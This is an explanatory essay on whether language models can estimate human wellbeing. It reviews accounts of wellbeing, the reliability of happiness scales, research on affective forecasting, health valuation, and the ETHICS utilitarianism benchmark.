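# Can language models estimate human wellbeing well enough to ground welfare-based objectives?

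## What a wellbeing estimate is, and how it can be tested

A welfare-based objective gives an AI system the goal of improving people's welfare, or wellbeing, which means how good their lives are for them. This can differ from giving them what they ask for or approve of. The system therefore needs to estimate how good each outcome would be for the people it affects. For example, a woman might ask an AI assistant whether to accept a job that pays a third more in a city where she knows nobody. An assistant that only follows instructions can draft the acceptance letter or give the answer it guesses she wants. An assistant that aims at her welfare has to estimate whether her life would be better with more money or with more friends.

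A woman deciding whether to move would need only a ranking of her two options if she knew how each would turn out. Because she doesn't, she also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose her life now is a 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that moving has a 60% chance of raising it to 8 and a 40% chance of leaving her lonely. Moving averages 6.8 if being lonely would put her at 5, which makes staying better, but 7.2 if it would put her at 6, which makes moving better. The outcomes are in the same order in both cases, and only the distances between them differ. Distances also matter when one person gains and another loses, as would happen if her elderly father depended on her living nearby.

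Most AI assistants are language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. This training lets them answer questions such as "How satisfied would this person be, from 0 to 10?" Developers then usually train the model further on people's preferences. Raters compare candidate answers and mark the ones they prefer. A reward model learns to score answers as the raters would, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

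Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this works when people can judge success immediately, such as whether code runs. It works much worse for relationships and hard decisions, where what a user wants to hear often differs from what would serve her best. They want developers to offer an opt-in mode that optimises for long-term wellbeing. A person or model would then have to estimate how things went for the user, or how they are likely to go. Errors in that estimate would do more harm than errors in an ordinary survey, because a system optimising for high scores tends to find the cases where the scores are too high.

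### Three accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good for the person living it, and so about what a correct estimate would be.

On a hedonist account, wellbeing depends on how good or bad a person feels, so a correct estimate for the job offer would add up the woman's pleasant and unpleasant experiences in each city. On desire theories, a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. The estimate would then have to measure how far each life matches her wants, including those she might never know were satisfied, such as her wish that her old friends still think well of her. According to objective-list theories, a range of things, such as knowledge and achievement, are good for her whether or not she enjoys them, and an estimate would need a weight for each.

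Suppose she moves, gets the senior post she has wanted for ten years, and spends most evenings mildly miserable. A hedonist may put her life at 5 and a desire theorist at 8 without either making a factual mistake. A model's estimate of 7 could be too high by the hedonist's standard and too low by the desire theorist's.

In a November 2025 report, the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that evaluates interventions by their effect on wellbeing, matched these theories to survey questions. Questions about feelings fit hedonism best, questions about satisfaction fit desire theories, and questions about meaning and purpose fit some version of the objective list. The last match is loose, because typical questions are about whether the things a person does in life feel worthwhile to her, while a list theorist cares whether they *are* worthwhile. Researchers rarely have data on all three,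 and the institute describes people in its field as "data omnivores" who use whatever data they can get.

Anderson and colleagues don't commit to any one theory either. They define wellbeing by a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, and give the example of athletes, who may be in real discomfort while they train and still be proud of it. This definition is reasonable for motivating a product but too open for testing an estimate, because the tester needs something definite to compare the estimate with.

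### What researchers measure

The most common measure of wellbeing is life satisfaction, a person's own rating of their life as a whole. The usual question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered from 0 to 10. One point on such a scale for one year is a WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year. Analysts can use WELLBYs to compare, for instance, psychotherapy with cash transfers. The British Treasury's guidance defines the WELLBY in terms of life satisfaction. The Happier Lives Institute uses the term more broadly and has doubts about whether life satisfaction matters more than happiness.

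Other researchers ask about feelings as they happen. In experience sampling, a beeper or phone prompts people throughout the day to record how they feel. This avoids memory errors but costs much more than asking a single question, so large surveys often ask people how happy they felt yesterday instead.

Economists have traditionally preferred a third source, choices. If the woman takes the job, they infer that she values it more than staying. Data on choices are plentiful, and using them doesn't require trusting a number someone made up. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* recounts that economists came to associate "utility" with preferences and effectively gave up measuring feelings until interest returned in the 1970s.

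The trouble with choices is that they may not track how things feel. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separated several meanings that the single word "utility" had run together:

- *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and observers infer it from those choices.
- *Experienced utility* is how good or bad an experience is while it lasts. Its value at a single moment is instant utility.
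- *Remembered utility* is the person's verdict on the experience afterwards.
- *Predicted utility* is how good or bad she expects it to be. People's forecasts of their own feelings are often wrong, and wrong in regular ways.

An experiment with cold water shows that people can prefer to repeat an experience that involved more discomfort. Thirty-two people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenter secretly let the water warm to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half of them did the long trial first. When asked later which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the long one, as did 65% of the 37 new people in a repeat of the experiment.

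The long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus another half minute of it. Kahneman and colleagues set out axioms under which the total utility of an episode lasting $T$ is the area under the curve of instant utility $u(t)$:

$$U = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt$$

Most participants felt the warming, and their average rating on a pain meter from 0 to 14 fell from 8.5 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at 90. If the pain fell steadily, the extra 30 seconds added about 190 point-seconds of it. Yet 17 of these 21 people chose to repeat the long trial. Their memories seem to have followed a peak-end rule, which averages the worst moment and the last one. The rule gives the long trial a score of roughly 6.5 and the short one 8.5, so the long one would be remembered as less painful. Only five of the eleven people who felt no clear drop in pain chose the long trial.

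The laboratory episodes were short, but the same pattern appeared in a Toronto hospital, where patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. Their later judgments of the procedure correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average and at 0.03 with the procedure's length. For 53 other patients, an observer in the room made the minute-by-minute ratings instead, and the peak-end average of those ratings correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later judgments. So an outsider can estimate some kinds of utility quite well, though here the observer's ratings predicted how patients remembered the procedure.

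The choice of training target therefore matters as much as how well a language model fits it. A model trained on what the cold-water participants chose, or what they remembered, will recommend the longer immersion. It would have to learn from the meter readings and add them up over time to recommend the shorter one.

### The dispute over happiness scales

Adding up readings only makes sense if the numbers can be treated as quantities. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur 2025, revised June 2026) distinguishes three worries about survey scales. The questions may not capture what researchers want to know. A 6 may not mean the same thing for two people, or for the same person a year later. And a move from 3 to 4 may not represent the same amount of change as a move from 7 to 8.

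Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, took the problem of unequal steps further than earlier work had. Their argument holds even if everyone answers carefully and uses the scale in the same way. An earlier version of the paper (Bond and Lang, 2014) gives a small example in which two groups say how happy they are by choosing one of three answers. In both groups, 55% pick the lowest answer, "not too happy". In group A, 25% pick the middle answer and 20% pick the top one, "very happy", compared with 30% and 15% in group B.

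Scoring the answers 0, 1 and 2, from least to most happy, gives group A a higher average than group B, 0.65 against 0.60. But happiness presumably comes in more than three grades. Suppose it follows a bell curve in each group, and everyone moves from one answer to the next at the same two points on the happiness scale, 0 and 1. Group A has more people at the top and just as many at the bottom, so its curve must be wider, which also puts more people at very low levels of happiness. The same answers now give averages of −0.18 for group A and −0.14 for group B, making group B the happier one.

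Bell curves are not the culprit. If all we know about happiness is its order, then any stretching of the scale that preserves the order fits the answers equally well. Replace each person's happiness $X$ with $e^{cX}$, where $c$ is a positive number. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the new average is

$$e^{\,c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The term with $\sigma^2$ grows with the square of $c$, so for a large enough $c$ the group with the wider spread comes out ahead, however far behind it started. A mirror-image transformation puts that group behind instead. Bond and Lang took nine prominent areas of happiness research and reversed the standard result in each, using transformations they consider plausible. The empirical companion paper, also titled *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, lists the nine areas, which include the effects of marriage, children and disability,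 and comparisons between countries.

Kaiser and Vendrik, in *How Threatening are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that a reversal would require people to answer the scales in implausible ways, which earlier evidence contradicts. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used roughly 700,000 observations from Britain, Germany and Australia to test whether satisfaction in one year predicted moving house, leaving a partner, changing jobs or going to hospital in the next. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction number predicted the action better than a set of economic and social variables combined, though several of the margins were thin (for moving house in Germany, satisfaction explained 9.1% of the variation and the other variables 8.9%). The chance of leaving fell in a nearly straight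 line as satisfaction rose.

That result makes it very hard to argue that the numbers are noise. It is weaker evidence that equal steps on the scale reflect equal differences in feeling. Answers and actions could have a straight-line relationship even if answers and the urge to leave both have curved relationships with feeling, because the two curves could cancel out.

Kaiser and Lepinteur measured the steps directly by having 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain arrange sliders on a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers from 0 to 10 to be. They scored how unequal the steps were in each arrangement by dividing the standard deviation of the step sizes by its largest possible value. A score of 0 means equal steps, and a score of 1 means that a single step takes up the entire scale. The average score was between 0.15 and 0.20, and about 36% of the people who passed the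 checks said they had meant the steps to be equal.

They then recomputed 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers. If any order-preserving stretch is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign. If the stretch can be no more uneven than the average respondent's, the figure drops to 25%, and hardly any of the papers' statistically significant main findings change sign. Bond and Lang are therefore right that sign changes are possible, but this evidence suggests they are mostly wrong about how likely those changes are.

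The relative sizes of effects are much less robust. Across nine studies, the ratio between the harm of unemployment and the benefit of a unit of log income ranged from about 2 to about 5 under the same mild stretching. In a separate analysis of American data, the yearly income needed to make up for being unemployed was about 226,000 dollars assuming equal steps, and ranged from 186,000 to 312,000 dollars without that assumption. The woman with the job offer is asking about this kind of trade-off, between money and something else that matters to her.

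A separate difficulty is that people differ in how they use the same scale. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues asked about 3,350 online workers questions that had the same objective answer for everyone. They found substantial differences in scale use, which correlated with demographic traits. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the unevenness of the steps between points on people's scales had little to do with such traits. Both findings can be true, because two people can use equal steps while one of them answers a point higher throughout. Liu and Netzer (2023) tried to avoid the whole problem by using response times as a clue to how strongly people feel. Their data supported the usual statistical assumptions for some common questions but not for others.

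*A Happy Probability* (2024) sensibly suggests that researchers ask how close the scales are to quantities, rather than whether they are quantities or mere rankings. The evidence so far suggests that they are fairly close, but not close enough to take exchange rates at face value. This doesn't prevent anyone from checking whether a model correctly predicts that a person will answer 7, but it becomes a problem when a system then adds that 7 to someone else's 4.

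### Four tests of an estimate

The least demanding test is *ranking*, which checks whether cases with higher estimates turn out better. A simple score is the percentage of pairs of cases that the estimates put in the right order, where guessing gets 50%. Correlations measure something similar.

*Calibration* means that the sizes are also right. Cases estimated at 7 should average 7, and estimated gains of one point should average one point. Here are a model's estimates of life satisfaction for five invented people, beside their own answers.

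| Person | Estimate | Own answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3 | +3.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5 | +1.4 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 6 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 8 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 9 | −1.4 |

The ranking is perfect: all ten pairs are in the right order. To see how large the errors are, write $\hat{y}_i$ for the estimate for person $i$, $y_i$ for that person's answer and $n$ for the number of people. The mean absolute error is

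$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{y}_i - y_i\right|$$

which here is 7.4 / 5, or 1.48 points. The figure means little without something to compare it with. Guessing 6 for everybody would give an error of 1.8, so a model with a flawless ranking is only about a third of a point better than a constant.

A regression of outcomes on estimates shows what has gone wrong. It fits the line

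$$y_i = a + b\,\hat{y}_i + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is whatever the line leaves unexplained. Good calibration means that $a$ is close to 0 and $b$ close to 1. For these five people $b$ is 3.75 and $a$ is −19.3, so a difference of one point between two estimates corresponds to almost four points between the people. Raising person 1 to the level of person 3 would look like a gain of 0.8 when it is really a gain of 3. A system that weighed it against a loss of one point to somebody else, correctly estimated, would turn it down.

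The estimates in the table are compressed, spanning 1.6 points while the answers span 6. Some compression is appropriate when a model has limited information. The slope $b$ equals the correlation between estimates and outcomes, multiplied by the spread of the outcomes and divided by the spread of the estimates. If a model has only enough information to reach a correlation of 0.5, its estimates should spread half as widely as the outcomes, which makes $b$ equal to 1. A model that spread them further would be overconfident. The correlation in the table is 0.99, so limited information doesn't justify the compression there.

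Errors can also cancel out between groups of people, so *accuracy across groups* needs its own check, which is the average signed error, $\hat{y}_i - y_i$, within each group. If persons 1 and 2 live in a poor country and the other three in a rich one, the model overestimates wellbeing in the poor country by 2.2 points and underestimates it in the rich one by about 0.5. The average error over all five people is only 0.6, but a system using these estimates would give far too little priority to helping the people who are worst off. With real data, some of a gap like this could come from the groups using the scale differently, and we can't tell how much from the errors alone.

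For someone giving advice, the test that counts most is *accuracy about the effects of a change*. A model can describe people correctly as they are and still be wrong about what would happen if something in their lives changed. People with many friends nearby may report higher satisfaction partly because cheerful people make friends easily. A model that had learned the pattern perfectly would then exaggerate what the woman loses by moving. Nobody can observe her both moving and staying, so the cleanest evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the change. The true average effect is then the difference between the two groups' average outcomes,

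$$\tau = \bar{y}_{\text{changed}} - \bar{y}_{\text{unchanged}}$$

and the test is how close the model's estimate comes to $\tau$, in sign and in size.

The Happier Lives Institute applied the same reasoning to symptoms of depression and anxiety, which many trials measure instead of happiness or life satisfaction. It wanted to know whether the symptom measures could stand in for the other two. Using studies that had measured both symptoms and happiness or satisfaction, it compared how much psychotherapy, other psychological programmes and cash transfers changed each. It compared effects rather than correlations because two measures can correlate across people and still respond differently to a treatment. Effects on happiness and satisfaction were on average 1.22 times as large as effects on symptoms, or 1.07 times after the institute excluded one cash-transfer study with unusual results.

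## How well people predict their own feelings

When people make a decision, they have to estimate how something that hasn't happened yet would feel, just as the model does. Psychologists call this affective forecasting, and they have spent decades comparing people's forecasts with how they later felt. The accuracy of these forecasts matters here because language models learn from human raters and from human writing, which includes many guesses about events the writers never experienced. If people share a mistake about what makes them happy, a model can learn it from either source.

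People predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel better or worse, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of the field. They are much less accurate about how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last, and they usually overestimate both, a tendency known as the impact bias.

### Neglected coping

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked students at the University of Texas how happy they were in general, on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had never been through a break-up also predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and their average prediction was 3.89. The 36 students whose relationships had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42, which was no lower than the 5.27 average for the current happiness of those making the predictions. Single students predicted the effect of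 a new relationship far more accurately. Their average prediction for six months into one was 5.79, and students in relationships averaged 5.91 if the relationship was up to six months old and 5.71 if it was older.

This study compared one group's forecasts with another group's reports, so other explanations are possible. Perhaps students who break up care less about relationships. The forecasters may also have imagined being left, when many of the students who had broken up had ended the relationship themselves. Gilbert and colleagues therefore turned to assistant professors, who presumably never want their university to refuse them tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected their happiness to average 3.42 over the first five years after a refusal. People who had been refused tenure in the past five years reported 4.71, though there were only seven of them. For the following five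 years, the forecast of 4.97 was close to the reported 5.23, so the professors expected to recover, but more slowly than people actually did.

A third study followed the same people over time. Voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas predicted how happy they would be a month later if their candidate won and if their candidate lost. The researchers later reached 25 of them by telephone. Those on the losing side had predicted a happiness rating of 4.07 after a loss but reported 5.33. Their rating of how good a governor the winner, George W. Bush, would be also rose from 2.93 to 3.60 before he took office, a change they had not predicted.

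Gilbert and colleagues think that changes of mind like this one explain much of the error. People make excuses, find something good in what happened and decide that they never wanted what they lost. The researchers call these habits the psychological immune system. It works best when people don't notice it, so they leave it out of their forecasts, a mistake the researchers call immune neglect. That would explain why the errors in the first three studies were much larger for bad events than for good ones, although losses may also seem bigger to people than gains.

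Laboratory experiments tested the idea more directly. Participants received bad news that was either easy to explain away, such as an unflattering personality verdict from a computer program, or hard to explain away, such as one from a team of skilled clinicians. Other participants predicted how they would feel in each case. They expected their unhappiness to last equally long in both cases, and they predicted more unhappiness than the people who received the news felt.

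### The focusing illusion

People overestimate how much living somewhere sunny improves life satisfaction, and coping doesn't explain this error. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own life satisfaction from −5 to +5, and others estimated the rating of a student at another university who shared their values and interests. After adjustment for demographic differences, the students' own ratings in the two regions differed by 0.01 points. Midwesterners had expected Californians to be 0.57 points more satisfied, and Californians had expected a difference of 0.64 points in the same direction.

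The forecasters were right that students in California were more satisfied with their climate, by 2.35 points, but this made no visible difference to how satisfied they were with their lives. People comparing two places think about how the places differ, while people living in one of them think about exams, money and friends. Schkade and Kahneman attribute the forecasters' mistake to the focusing illusion, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one attends to while making a judgment. The advantage forecasters predicted for California disappeared once Schkade and Kahneman controlled for how satisfied the forecasters expected people to be with, for example, the winter weather.

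People may also judge a condition by imagining how it begins. Schkade and Kahneman suggest that people trying to imagine being paraplegic imagine becoming paraplegic. The researchers asked 119 students about paraplegics' moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic estimated 43% bad moods and 32% good, while those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20% bad and 53% good. This is mildly encouraging for language models, because their training text includes first-hand accounts as well as guesses.

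The Happier Lives Institute's review describes a case of the illusion similar to the choice between a better-paid job and nearby friends. Students waiting to be randomly assigned university dormitories expected the buildings to affect their happiness more than the social life would. When asked directly, the same students said that social life mattered more. They focused on the buildings when comparing dormitories because the buildings differed a lot and the social life didn't. A salary that is a third higher is similarly easy to see and compare.

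### Does the question create the bias?

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that a good part of the impact bias comes from how researchers ask about feelings. In a typical study, researchers tell people to imagine that their candidate has lost and then ask how happy they will feel in general. After the election, they ask how happy people are feeling in general, without mentioning the election. The wording is nearly the same, but someone who has just imagined a defeat may well take the first question to be about the defeat, in which case people are answering different questions before and after the election.

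Levine and colleagues tested this on the 2008 American presidential election, with 394 students who clearly preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain. Before the vote, half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and the other half predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording made little difference to the predictions. On a scale from 1 to 9, Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 for how they would feel in general and 7.50 for how they would feel about his winning.

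After the vote, the choice of question mattered a great deal. Students who reported their happiness in general had overestimated the effect of the result, and McCain's supporters were far less unhappy than they had predicted. Among students who reported their feelings about the result, McCain's supporters had predicted accurately and Obama's were slightly happier than they had expected. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 for the specific question and 0.30 for the general one.

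Two further results support this explanation. When Levine and colleagues asked people how they had understood the general forecasting question, between 75% and 81% chose the narrow reading, depending on how the options were worded. Making the question clearer also reduced the bias. Students whose exam grades were lower than they had hoped had underestimated their general happiness afterwards by 1.94 points. The error was 0.63 points for other students, who had first answered questions about how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood.

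In that study, about two thirds of the bias came from how people interpreted the question, and a third remained. This suggests that people are somewhat better forecasters than the full bias implied, but it doesn't help anyone who collects such answers to train a model. If people answer a question about their lives as though it were about the event, the data will exaggerate the event's effect on their lives.

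In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert, two of the psychologists behind the original studies, criticized the 2012 paper's review of earlier research. They objected that it left out many studies that contradicted its claim, classified studies by a faulty scheme, miscoded some of them, and pooled conditions designed to produce opposite effects. Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same after the exclusions and recoding that Wilson and Gilbert wanted.

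The two sides partly agree, since Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness. Lench and Levine later reported preliminary findings consistent with that view in a project summary on the grants database Grantome. People overestimated how often and for how long they would feel an emotion, but predicted its intensity far more accurately. These findings come from the same researchers, so they are not an independent replication.

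### Predictions five years ahead

A better way to settle the matter is to ask people for forecasts without mentioning any event. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2019) used such forecasts from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large annual survey. From 1991 to 2004, it asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10, and then how they thought they would feel in five years.

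Odermatt and Stutzer compared the forecasts people made in their first interview after a major event with their life satisfaction five years later. They measured both against each person's own level well before the event, so that habitual optimists and pessimists don't distort the result, and adjusted for age, year and region. The figures below are points of life satisfaction relative to that earlier level.

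| Event | Effect in the first year | Predicted effect in five years | Actual effect after five years | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.14 |

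People's predictions were too pessimistic after the first three events and too optimistic after marriage, though the errors for disability and marriage are only weakly significant. The errors for separation and divorce could easily be due to chance.

Odermatt and Stutzer describe a forecast as a weighted average of how things will be and how they are now:

$$\text{forecast} = (1-\alpha)\,U_{\text{later}} + \alpha\,U_{\text{now}}$$

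Here $\alpha$ is the share of the coming adjustment the person fails to foresee. An $\alpha$ of 0 means a perfect forecast, and an $\alpha$ of 1 means the person expects always to feel as they do today. Newly widowed people were at −1.24, were heading for +0.02 and predicted −0.62, almost exactly halfway, so their $\alpha$ was 0.50. For unemployment $\alpha$ was 0.33, for disability 0.56 and for marriage 0.48. People expected their feelings to fade, but only by about half to two thirds as much as they did.

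People who were still widowed five years later made an error of the same size, 0.63, so failing to foresee that they would find someone new doesn't seem to explain it. People who lost their jobs because a plant closed, which has little to do with their outlook, underestimated their later satisfaction by 0.49 points, more than twice the error for unemployment in general. This suggests that the error doesn't arise just because gloomy people are more likely to lose their jobs. Odermatt and Stutzer also tested whether people had come to use the scale differently, so that a 7 meant less to them than before. They compared people's ratings of the previous year with the ratings they had given at the time, and found no sign of such a change for widowhood or unemployment.

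The bias is real, but smaller here than in the early studies. The largest error is 0.63 on an eleven-point scale, while the students imagining a break-up were off by about 1.5 on a seven-point scale. Some of the difference probably comes from the clearer comparison. Some may also arise because the Germans were already living with the event, while the students had to imagine it. A language model asked about an invented person would also be making predictions without living through the event.

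### Events that fade and events that don't

People adapt much more to some events than to others. If they adapted equally to everything, and underestimated this equally, their forecasts would exaggerate every effect but still put the effects in the right order.

Life satisfaction fell most steeply after people were widowed, and it also recovered most fully. It was 1.24 points lower in the first year, 0.48 in the second and 0.20 in the third, and after that the effect was close to zero. The gain from marriage also shrank to almost nothing within five years, though an earlier version of the paper (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2015) cites a study in which married people kept some of it.

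Unemployment and disability have larger lasting effects. Five years after losing their jobs, people were still 0.16 points below their earlier level, even though this average includes those who had found work. The few who stayed unemployed for the whole five years showed no adaptation. If anything, they had been too optimistic about how they would feel, although the group was too small to be sure. Disability still lowered scores by 0.29 points after five years and by 0.37 points after six or more.

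The Happier Lives Institute argues that mental illness and chronic pain are especially hard to get used to because they keep drawing people's attention. In one study it cites, people with chronic pain were less satisfied with their lives than people with severe physical impairments. In another, respondents expected people to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia, but people actually adapt better to paraplegia.

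Some patients with bowel disease have an ostomy, an operation that diverts waste through an opening in the abdomen. Patients whose ostomy was reversible were less satisfied with their lives than those whose ostomy was permanent. The institute attributes this to people coming to terms more easily with something they can't change.

According to the University of Basel's *Happiness research* (2019), a press statement about Odermatt and Stutzer's study, people tend to adapt easily to material goods and less easily to social circumstances. They are therefore most likely to mispredict their feelings when they have to give up one for the other. If that holds for the woman with the job offer, the pleasure of the higher salary will wear off sooner than the loneliness, and she will probably give the salary too much weight in her forecast.

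### Patients and the public

These errors have had the most practical consequences in health. Riis and colleagues (2005), whose results the Happier Lives Institute summarises, studied people with kidney failure who depended on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood. On a scale from −2 to +2, the patients' average mood was 0.7 and healthy people's was 0.8. Both groups overestimated this difference. Healthy people predicted that their mood would be −0.4 if they were patients, and patients predicted that theirs would be 1.2 if they were healthy.

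In a study also included in the institute's review, Walsh and Ayton (2009) compared healthy people with people who had one of several chronic conditions, including diabetes, asthma and epilepsy. Healthy people rated their happiness at 6.3 out of 9 and people with a condition rated theirs at 5.9, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The healthy group had expected a rating of 3.9 for life with one of the conditions.

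People who have an illness can still mispredict how they would feel without it. Kidney patients awaiting a transplant expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points on a 100-point scale within a year. Afterwards, they rated the improvement at 15 points. They also remembered their quality of life before the transplant as worse than they had reported at the time, so even 15 may be too high.

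Health agencies compare treatments using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is calculated by multiplying years of life by a value for the person's health during those years. Full health is worth 1 and death 0. A common way to find these values is the time trade-off, in which an interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with some condition. Someone who answers eight has valued the condition at 0.8.

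By convention, the answers come from the general public. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, from the health economics society ISPOR, describes new British values based on interviews with 1,200 adults chosen to represent the population. The interviews covered mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The worst state had a value of −0.567, meaning that the public considered it worse than being dead. Anxiety and depression reduced the values more than in the 1990s set, a shift in the direction the adaptation evidence supports.

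Patients often value a health state more highly than the public does. *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* (2025) compared 72 survivors of thyroid cancer with 70 members of the public. Both groups valued the same ten descriptions of life with a small thyroid tumour. The survivors' values were 0.044 higher on average, which means the public would give up about five more months out of ten years to be rid of the disease. In another comparison, however, the public gave higher values than patients with breast and colorectal cancer did. A 2010 review of 30 time trade-off studies found a gap when patients valued their own health, but not when both groups valued written descriptions.

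That last result fits the focusing illusion. Anyone reading a written description of an illness focuses on the symptoms, while patients valuing their own health also consider the other parts of their lives. Adaptation widens the gap, because members of the public tend to imagine the shock of falling ill, while patients know what life was like afterwards.

The case for using the public's values is mostly about fairness. Taxpayers fund the treatment, and patients who have adapted may play down an impairment that others would pay a lot to avoid. Patients who don't bear the cost may also favour expensive treatments with small benefits. The case for using patients' values is that patients know what the condition is like.

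An agency that wants to respect what citizens would choose has good reason to ask the public. If it wants to know how patients' lives are going, it should ask patients how they feel as well as how many years of life they would give up for full health, because the answer about years still measures a preference. A dialysis patient in a good mood might trade several years for working kidneys because she wants to travel or have children. That trade could be a mistake on a hedonist account of wellbeing but right on a desire account.

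### The forecaster-or-experiencer test

Researchers can use these findings to check for errors in a model's estimates that ordinary accuracy scores miss. If they have both people's forecasts of how an event would feel and later reports from people living through it, they can ask the model the same question and see whether its answer is closer to the forecasts or the reports. A model that closely matches what most people expect could look well calibrated to raters who share that expectation and still be wrong about how the people affected feel.

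In the German panel, newly widowed people predicted, on average, that their life satisfaction would be 5.80 in five years, but average life satisfaction five years after widowhood was 6.84. A model asked to rate the life satisfaction of someone widowed five years ago would match the predictions if it answered 5.8 and the reported average if it answered 6.8.

Bereavement explains only part of the one-point gap, because widowed people are mostly old and older people tend to underestimate their future satisfaction anyway. It is therefore better to ask the model how much the event changes a person's satisfaction. On the adjusted figures, a model that has learned from people's forecasts will estimate that losing a spouse lowers satisfaction by about 0.6 points after five years, while one that has learned from their actual experience will estimate roughly no change.

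The difference could change whom a system helps. Suppose it has one place in a support programme and must choose between three people who, five years ago, lost a spouse, lost a job or became disabled. The forecasts imply that the widowed person has lost the most (0.62 points), followed by the disabled person (0.49) and the one who lost a job (0.38). Reports from people in those positions imply that the disabled person has lost the most (0.29), followed by the one who lost a job (0.16), and that the widowed person is back to normal.

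In the experience data, the widowed person has by far the largest loss in the first year. But over the six yearly readings from the event onwards, the losses add up to about 2.8 WELLBYs for disability, 2.2 for unemployment and 1.9 for widowhood. These totals leave out any decline before the event, such as during a spouse's last illness. A system that relied on the forecasts would rightly help the widowed person first, but it would keep giving her priority for years after the other two needed help more.

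## Ranking everyday scenarios by how pleasant they are

The first direct attempt to teach language models how good events are for people was part of ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 test questions about morality from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). One of its tasks covers utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. The task contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios, and for each pair a model has to pick the scenario that is more pleasant for the person in it. In one pair, someone goes on a first date, and her mother insists on either getting a text message during the date or coming along.

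### How workers wrote and ranked the scenarios

Online workers in the United States, Canada and Britain who had passed a qualification test wrote the scenarios in the first person, often starting several with the same sentence. They ranked the scenarios by how pleasant they were for the main character. In one example from the test, the main character is playing a computer game. From most to least pleasant, her cat sleeps on her lap, walks on the keyboard, scratches her, or spills coffee on the computer.

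Workers were told to rank scenarios as a typical American would, whatever their own tastes, and to write pairs whose order was subtle but uncontroversial. Things like helping a friend or finishing a novel counted as pleasant. Workers were also told to avoid pairs that differed only in an amount, such as finding $10 or $100, because ranking those requires no understanding of people.

Seven other workers then re-ranked each pair of neighbouring scenarios in a set. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the set only if a majority agreed with all of the original comparisons. They collected rankings instead of ratings partly because people would struggle to separate similar scenarios on a coarse numerical scale.

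### Learning a utility function from pairs

The model reads one scenario $s$ at a time and produces a single number, its utility $U(s)$. For each training pair, $s_1$ is the scenario that workers ranked higher, and the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(U(s_1) - U(s_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two utilities into the model's probability that $s_1$ is the more pleasant scenario.

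In the first-date example, the text message is $s_1$ and the mother's company is $s_2$. If the untrained model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the difference is −0.6, so the model assigns the right order a probability of only 0.35, and the loss is 1.04. Training raises the first number and lowers the second. If they reach 1.1 and −0.9, the difference is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The pressure to increase the difference equals 1 minus the probability, so it drops from 0.65 to 0.12. Developers commonly train reward models with the same loss.

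A model passes the test on a new pair if it gives the higher utility to the scenario that workers preferred. Guessing gets 50%.

| Model | Ordinary test (%) | Hard test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word averaging | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| BERT-base | 73.4 | 44.9 |
| BERT-large | 74.6 | 49.1 |
| GPT-3 | 73.7 | 64.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5 | 62.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9 | 67.4 |

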